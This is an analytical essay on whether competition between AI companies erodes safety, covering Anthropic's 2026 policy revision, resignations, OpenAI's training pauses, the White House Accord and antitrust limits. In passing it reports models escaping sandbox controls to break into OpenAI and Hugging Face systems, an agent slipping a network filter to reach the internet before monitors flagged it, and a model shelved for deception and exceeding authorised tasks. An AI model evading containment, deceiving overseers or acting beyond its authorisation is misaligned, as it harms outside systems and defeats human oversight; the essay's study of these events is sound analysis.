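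Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a safety "roadmap" whose goals are not "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The policy also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Time reported that the company would still delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

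In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
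- Governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

These reasons for thinking the old rule was unworkable may well be sincere, but they don't fully explain the change. The old policy already called for a pause if Anthropic couldn't meet the standard, and a company can always pause. Anthropic expected to miss the standard because of technical difficulty, but it was unwilling to pause because competitors might carry on. One executive told Time, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

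The revision weakened a promise about the future, but it doesn't show that Anthropic removed any protection from a model already in use. The company says the earlier policy led it to build filters, at a reasonable cost, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's better standards. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the other frameworks do exist, so rivals can evidently raise standards as well as lower them.

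The grades below separate the two questions, because a case can be strong on one and weak on the other.

| Case | Evidence that a standard fell | Evidence that rivals were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google after ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Strong | Strong: internal plans |
| Microsoft's Bing chat, 2023 | Moderate | Strong: executives' own words |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Moderate | Moderate: unnamed insiders |
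| o3 testing, 2025 | Moderate for time, weak for quality | Moderate: unnamed insiders |
| Late or missing documents, 2025 | Strong for disclosure, weak for testing | Weak |
| OpenAI's clause, 2025 | None, since it only gives permission | Strong: the rule mentions rivals |
| Anthropic's revision, 2026 | Strong for the promise to pause | Strong, alongside other causes |

### What staff said in 2026

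Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" and said they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, a qualification that most headlines about his resignation left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares by leaving before they vested, so he had no obvious financial motive. His testimony is good evidence that staff feel pressure to race, and slight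 evidence against Anthropic having already compromised safety because of it.

Two current Anthropic employees supported parts of the account. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, thought that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, but Anthropic had recently announced steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

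David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October with an essay in The Atlantic. He thought AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too fast to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

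Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture of trial and error, not just pressure from rivals to hurry. In this culture, the company looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he said get bigger as AI gets more capable. A company with no competitors could have the same culture if its leaders were confident that they could fix whatever went wrong. Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024, that safety had lost out to "shiny products", is similarly ambiguous, because a monopolist could also put products ahead of safety.

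Investors are another possible cause. In September 2026, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure to keep releasing better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had split up the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

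Pressure from investors is hard to separate from competition, though. Investors pay such high prices because they expect a company to beat its rivals, and they can move their money if it doesn't. A sole developer would still have investors who wanted revenue, but a few months' delay would cost them much less.

### Ratings and release dates

All of these cases may be unrepresentative, because journalists write about rushed launches and angry resignations but rarely about a test that went ahead on schedule. Companies have also paused work and held back models to their own disadvantage. A systematic measure would help, but the available ones disagree.

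The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C, though competition surely didn't weaken that year. But the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile to measure what companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Both projects changed their criteria and the set of companies they covered, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable. Companies could also be doing more safety work while telling the public less about it.

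The number of days between the end of training and release is hard to use as a measure, although it looks more objective, because developers seldom disclose when training ends. It has also become unclear what counts as the end, because companies keep training a model after its first version works and release several versions of it. A short gap might mean less testing, or it might mean that testing started earlier.

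### Evidence from other industries

Economists have better data on some older forms of competition. The closest parallel to AI development may be competition between scientists. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. A public database records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects attracted more competition, finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which makes it less likely that quality was lower only because promising proteins are harder to study.

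Competition for customers can also weaken safeguards that customers don't want. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in which private garages decided whether a car passed. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Lenient tests suited drivers but exposed other people to more pollution. An AI company whose users dislike refusals and delays has a similar incentive to weaken its safeguards.

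English hospitals show that the effect of competition depends on what buyers can see. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) examined reforms in the 1990s that made hospitals compete for contracts. Hospitals in more competitive areas shortened their waiting times, which buyers could observe, but had more deaths among heart-attack patients, which buyers couldn't observe. After 2006 the health service fixed prices and gave patients more choice and information. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that competition saved lives after these changes.

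These findings fit the theory that competition improves whatever the market rewards, and they weaken the claim that it always harms safety. They suggest that competition between AI companies will do the most harm to safety work that customers can't see, such as testing for rare but catastrophic failures. But none of the findings involves a product that might harm people on a catastrophic scale, where a company's fear for its own survival could matter more.

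### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody can observe the AI industry without competition, so researchers would need to study developers or projects that face less of it. They could copy Hill and Stein and compare teams inside one company, some working on models that must beat a rival's to market and others on models of similar capability with no close competitor. If both groups follow the same safety rules and have the same investors, differences in testing would be easier to attribute to competition.

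A researcher with access to internal schedules could also check whether companies shortened planned tests after a rival's surprise release. ChatGPT in November 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 both put sudden pressure on other developers. The schedules matter because a company that cut a test short could otherwise claim it had always planned that length.

Such a study would have to measure safety work per model as well as in total. Competition brings investment into the industry, so a company might hire more safety researchers every year and still give each model less attention. The study would also have to account for models becoming more dangerous. The number of hours of testing that was adequate for GPT-4 could be much too low for a system that can break into other companies' computers.

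Measuring the effect of competition requires comparing a developer's safety work with what it would do without rivals. That developer may not be very safe either, because it would still ignore part of the harm to outsiders and might be overconfident. Outside evaluators could start collecting the missing data now if companies let them record when each test began, how much time the company had planned for it, and who decided to stop.

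## Have AI companies held back when it cost them?

If the racing argument is right that no developer can slow down alone, companies will almost never withhold a finished model or stop training while their rivals carry on. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each did so more than once. How much this weakens the argument depends on what they gave up, what prompted them, and what their rivals did next.

### A model too good at hacking

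In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, because the model was far better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

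On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore cost Anthropic about two months of general sales, though withholding a model because it is so powerful is also good publicity. This is one of the better examples of voluntary restraint because Anthropic responded to the model's capabilities without waiting for an accident.

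Whatever Anthropic did, organisations had only a few months to prepare before other companies had models with similar abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking under its safety rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had a more urgent reason to slow down. In July it tested its models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and the early evidence about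 Astra as signs that the risks were growing. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks and apply to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company added stronger safeguards and launched the model anyway, as GPT-6 Astra. By 11 September the model was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie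 promises it's being responsible*). A company this short of computing power can serve customers with some of the computers freed by a training pause, so a short pause may cost it less than one might expect.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an AI agent in a sealed test environment exploited a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most advanced models, and abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. It kept ChatGPT and its other public services running as normal.

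This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Some of the setbacks will last longer, because the company no longer gives models live internet access during frontier training and must redo the work it threw away. But each pause followed an escape that OpenAI had failed to prevent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before any of its models broke into another organisation's computers. If so, OpenAI slowed down only after seeing the damage.

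### The model OpenAI skipped

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

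This decision is stronger evidence of OpenAI's willingness to hold back than the training pauses are, because the product was nearly finished, customers value persistence, and the model hadn't caused any publicly known accident. The commercial sacrifice was still fairly small. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for an upgrade. Whether OpenAI maintained its standard depends on how much better GPT-6.2 behaved, which we can't infer from the release date.

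Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also postponed the company's sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November. Public shareholders can push a company to hurry, so OpenAI's delay may have been a more important form of restraint than skipping one model. But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also expect a return.

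### The call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for humans to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

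The statement describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. This is strong evidence that senior people in the industry believe they can't slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because some of them had the authority to try slowing down and the belief gives them an excuse for carrying on.

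Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September, in the essay Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

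1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that companies could do this work without giving up their commercial advantage if they coordinated their pace, though a company slowing down alone can't expect to keep its advantage.

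Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman had already raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff. Martin thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, this is a stag hunt, since assurance wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

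### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks on their most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of board members to oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

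The Accord doesn't penalize companies that break it or limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". OpenAI had signed the Accord but was still free to launch new products, and it launched several on the same day, including a personal assistant.

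Outside evaluation did spread, however. Anthropic brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A competitor therefore took up the first step in Amodei's plan about two months after he proposed it. Anthropic's example may not have been the cause, since the Accord and OpenAI's own accidents could have led to the same result.

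Evaluators could make an agreement easier to keep by revealing a rival's speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though they don't slow anyone down themselves. The first results show that this will be hard. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could "accelerate other AI developers". Competition may therefore make companies hide the information that rivals would need to trust them. A possible solution is for evaluators to certify that a company is keeping to a limit without publishing how they know.

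### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced several delays at Anthropic. News reports sometimes ran them together, but they restrict different things:

- **Release:** Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. It set no end date.
- **Internal use:** It limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
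- **Training:** It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **Research:** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can still use it.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These transfers could slow the company more than a six-week delay, because they take some of the people who know how to make models more capable away from that work.

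Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, but Anthropic was under public pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company had also just raised $81 billion in the largest sale of shares to new investors on record. Because the sale was complete, Anthropic could announce bad news without endangering it.

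Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which doesn't fit well with the claim that markets force companies to race. AI shares had fallen in September after the leaders of several companies called for a slowdown, so perhaps investors fear a slowdown across the industry more than a brief delay at one company. The rise also suggests that investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic very little, which makes it a weaker example of costly restraint.

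Amodei believes Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He hopes this will start a "race to the top". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

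### Looking for something to limit

Companies can't agree to slow progress unless they can measure it. In November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Most AI models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If a model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually came next, its average loss over n tokens is

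L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random between four options. Lower numbers are better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own results although they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Giving rivals useful information puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, so doing it is somewhat better evidence that the company sincerely wants cooperation than calling for it would be.

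Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They suggest that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise only once developers had shown adequate safeguards. They want the race to continue within those limits, because they believe competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

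Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't measure the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. It is also easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If two companies stop at the same loss, and one then spends ten times as much as the other on teaching its model to write software and carry out long tasks, that company may have a much more dangerous model even though both obeyed the limit.

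A measure that works well for research can fail when it becomes a rule, because companies will look for ways around it. The disagreement is about a real technical problem, and both companies released data that they would normally keep secret. But by 4 December they were still discussing what to measure and had not agreed on any limit.

### Why companies can't simply make a deal

In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. The difficulty is competition law. In the US, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors plainly agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it had any benefits. Companies can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not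 to release better models for six months, they would be withholding products their customers wanted, and prosecutors could treat them as a cartel.

AI companies might not be able to use safety as a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, so its members should be allowed to refuse to compete on price. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress. The argument that racing makes AI less safe is also a claim that competition itself is harmful.

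Agreements about technology can be illegal even if they don't mention prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among AI companies to hold back technology that might endanger the public would be different, because the carmakers were holding back something that benefited it. A court might accept this distinction, but executives may not want their companies to be the first to test it.

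The law leaves room for weaker forms of cooperation. Companies can lobby together for regulation, and they can usually share safety research and develop technical standards if they don't use them to exclude rivals or limit sales. Each can decide independently to slow down. In Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, companies would individually adopt common limits, which is probably safer legally than signing a contract. But rivals have less assurance if a company can withdraw its promise at any time. Making the promise take effect only if a rival makes the same one gives more assurance, but also looks more like an agreement.

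Governments could solve this by exempting safety agreements from competition law or by imposing the same limit on everyone. Amodei prefers legislation. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A regulator would also have to make sure the rules didn't just protect the leading companies from new competitors, as critics of the slowdown suspect they would.

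Competition law explains why companies haven't signed an agreement to slow down, but not why they haven't done more on their own. Anthropic, for example, could make its 14-day wait longer without breaking any competition law.

### Commitments and their effect on speed

| Step | Whom it binds | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic alone | General release about two months later |
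| August pause | OpenAI alone | Two weeks for some training |
| September pause | OpenAI alone | 11 days, plus an abandoned training run |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI alone | Upgrade at most two months later |
| Employee statement | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | None directly |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None |
| Halt to general releases | Anthropic alone | Unknown, with no end date |
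| Postponed training | Anthropic alone | At least six weeks for one model |
| 14-day research wait | Anthropic alone, as an experiment | Up to 14 days for each new model |
| Limits on perplexity or capability | Nobody until companies agree | None yet |
| 60- to 90-day research wait | Nobody until Congress acts | None yet |

Each step that has slowed development or release so far binds only one company. Steps involving several companies either concern safety checks or still need an agreement.

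There was no sign of an overall slowdown by late November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR also calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

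These figures can't show that the pauses failed, because they mostly reflect work done before them, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been otherwise. They do help us to judge how large the pauses were. If rivals keep doubling their time horizons every 3.6 months, then over a delay of t months they improve by a factor of

2^(t/3.6).

An 11-day delay corresponds to an improvement of 7%, and a six-week delay to 30%, enough to raise a time horizon from 27 hours to 35. These figures probably overstate what a company loses by pausing, because its staff can usually continue other research. But six weeks still matters to a company with a short lead, and Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

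The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be needed to reach a critical level of capability. The six 14-day waits Anthropic would make on its own would then add at most 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the lower end of that range.

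### What restraint means for the racing argument

These cases refute the strongest version of the claim that no developer can slow down alone. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training twice and remained one of the leading companies. Anthropic postponed training without any promise from its rivals. So a company is wrong if it says competition makes even a delay of a few weeks impossible.

All the delays of known length were shorter than the few months that can separate the leading companies, so they don't show that a company could delay for a year without falling behind. The racing argument is consistent with some restraint by a company that has a lead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

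OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence for or against the claim that competition makes companies less careful. A company without rivals would also stop after its models broke into someone else's computers, because it would fear lawsuits, regulation and further damage. If the claim is right, we should expect companies to take too little care before an accident, and the ignored warnings reported by the New York Times are consistent with that. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's decision to skip GPT-6.1 are better evidence against the claim, because both companies acted on what they knew about a model before any general release.

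Amodei proposes a research wait of 60 to 90 days if the law binds every frontier company, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own. If competition accounts for the difference, it removes between 77% and 84% of the wait that Amodei thinks appropriate. This estimate is rough because Anthropic calls its wait a first small step and might extend it, the legal version would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a long wait is easy to propose when it may never become law. Still, the gap suggests that one of the industry's strongest advocates of caution is willing to do much less alone than it would accept as a common rule.

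It would be fairer to say in advance what would count against the racing argument. Otherwise, people who believe it could dismiss any example of restraint because it was too short, cost the company too little or came too late, and the argument would be impossible to test. It would count against the argument if a company held back before any accident and kept waiting after a rival overtook it, or if rivals slowed down in response to one company's delay. Anthropic's halt to general releases could test the first of these, because it has no end date and the company may have to decide whether to continue it after a competitor launches something better.

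## Is "arms race" an accurate description of AI development?

AI companies and governments compete, and some of them hurry because their rivals do. Calling this an arms race is a stronger claim, because it implies that the rivals are building up military power against each other. It also suggests a comparison with the buildup of battleships before 1914 and of nuclear missiles during the Cold War.

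### Four tests

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions that have conflicting purposes or fear each other. The expansion of the United States navy in the 1880s and 1890s doesn't qualify, because it apparently wasn't a response to any other power. Huntington also thought that what looked like a general arms race among many countries was really several rivalries between pairs.

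The strategist Colin Gray gave a similar definition in 1971. As quoted in *The Concept of Arms Race, Sino-Soviet-American Relations, and the Persian Gulf War* (2019), it requires parties that see themselves as adversaries and are increasing or improving their armaments "at a rapid rate". Together, the two definitions give four tests:

1. Are the parties rival states or coalitions?
2. Is the purpose military?
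3. Does each side build because the other does?
4. Is the growth abnormally fast?

Scholars disagree about how fast military spending must grow to indicate an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre uses a standard from the political scientist Michael Wallace. By that standard, military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, Jennings (1974) required growth of at least 5% a year for at least three years, with a matching increase by the other side. Even by this lower standard, the Cold War competition only just qualified. Between 1947 and 1973, American military spending grew by about 6% a year and Soviet spending by 5% to 7%. Wallace's standard would exclude that period as a whole, though not its most intense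 years. Since the best-known arms race can fail a growth test, failing one would be only weak evidence that AI development isn't an arms race.

Whether an arms race is a mistake is a separate question. Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that building up arms can be a state's best policy if its situation requires it, even at some risk of war, and that build-ups make war unnecessarily likely only when they don't suit the state's situation. The historical record is mixed. Of the twelve races on Huntington's list that had ended by the time of a 1987 reprint, five ended in a world war, three ended in arms control, and four petered out.

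### Military AI

Military AI clearly meets the first criterion for an arms race. Scharre accepts that the United States and China have roughly comparable capabilities and that their defence policies depend heavily on each other.

Many critics object on the second test. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who argued that technological competition across whole economies, as well as in warfare, is "not really an arms race". Scharre likewise compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile. Such technologies can still determine which countries are powerful. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7% in Russia. By 1914 Europeans controlled over 80% of the world's land. But factories and railways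 shifted power mostly by making countries richer.

This is a good objection to calling all AI development an arms race, but a weaker one to the term "military AI arms race", because armies do build AI into weapons. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission.

AI is too small a share of military spending to cause abnormal growth in the total. Scharre cites an estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In her summary of a later interview with him, Luisa Rodriguez puts AI's share at roughly 1%. At that share, doubling AI spending in a year would add only one percentage point to the budget's growth.

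But this makes the test nearly impossible for a cheap technology to pass. Huntington counted races in a single kind of weapon, such as warships or aircraft, so it seems fairer to look at how fast AI spending is growing. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. This isn't really comparable with the $5 billion of 2020, because it includes drones and other vehicles. If it were, spending would have grown by 18% a year, well within Wallace's range for an arms race. It's therefore unclear whether military AI passes the growth test, and Scharre's 2020 figure is too old to settle the question.

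The remaining test, whether each side builds because the other does, is also hard to apply. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) lists three possible causes of an arms race as new technology that governments dare not ignore, pressure from industry and politics at home, and reaction to a rival. All three could be driving military AI. The clearest evidence of reaction concerns speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what America should do if its competitors' autonomous weapons made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than its own forces did. Scharre describes a possible "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more to keep up, until people can no longer control how a war escalates. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with high-speed trading, but a regulator can make them halt trading when prices move too fast,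 whereas countries have no such regulator.

Scharre denies that there is an arms race, but he still expects competition to make military AI less safe. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. The case shows that armed forces will cut tests to save time, but it is poor evidence that competition between states causes them to do so.

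### Hacking and the meaning of "weapon"

Long before today's models existed, Geist (2016) argued in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that the race was "already well under way" because AI research had been connected with defence for so long. He added that some of the riskiest military uses of AI don't involve choosing and attacking targets. But a long connection with defence isn't enough to show an arms race. The internet also came out of military research, and James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

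The case for calling AI development an arms race has been stronger since 2026. Lewis called AI "a software tool and not easily made lethal", but that description is harder to defend for models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. A government with access to such a model can use it against an enemy almost immediately, even though the company built it to write software for customers. "AI is not a weapon" is therefore no longer a safe generalisation about frontier models, although not every chatbot is a weapon.

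### Commercial models and superintelligence

Competition between frontier developers looks like a race in almost every way, but not like a military one. Companies react to each other, as Google did to ChatGPT, and their spending is growing very fast. US private investment in AI reached over $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's total, according to a Stanford figure in Pearls and Irritations' *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems*. That is more than 20 times the Pentagon's AI research spending in fiscal 2020. But most of the companies' leading rivals are in the same country, and they are competing for customers. Scharre notes that adding private investment to the military total makes the race look bigger but less like an arms race.

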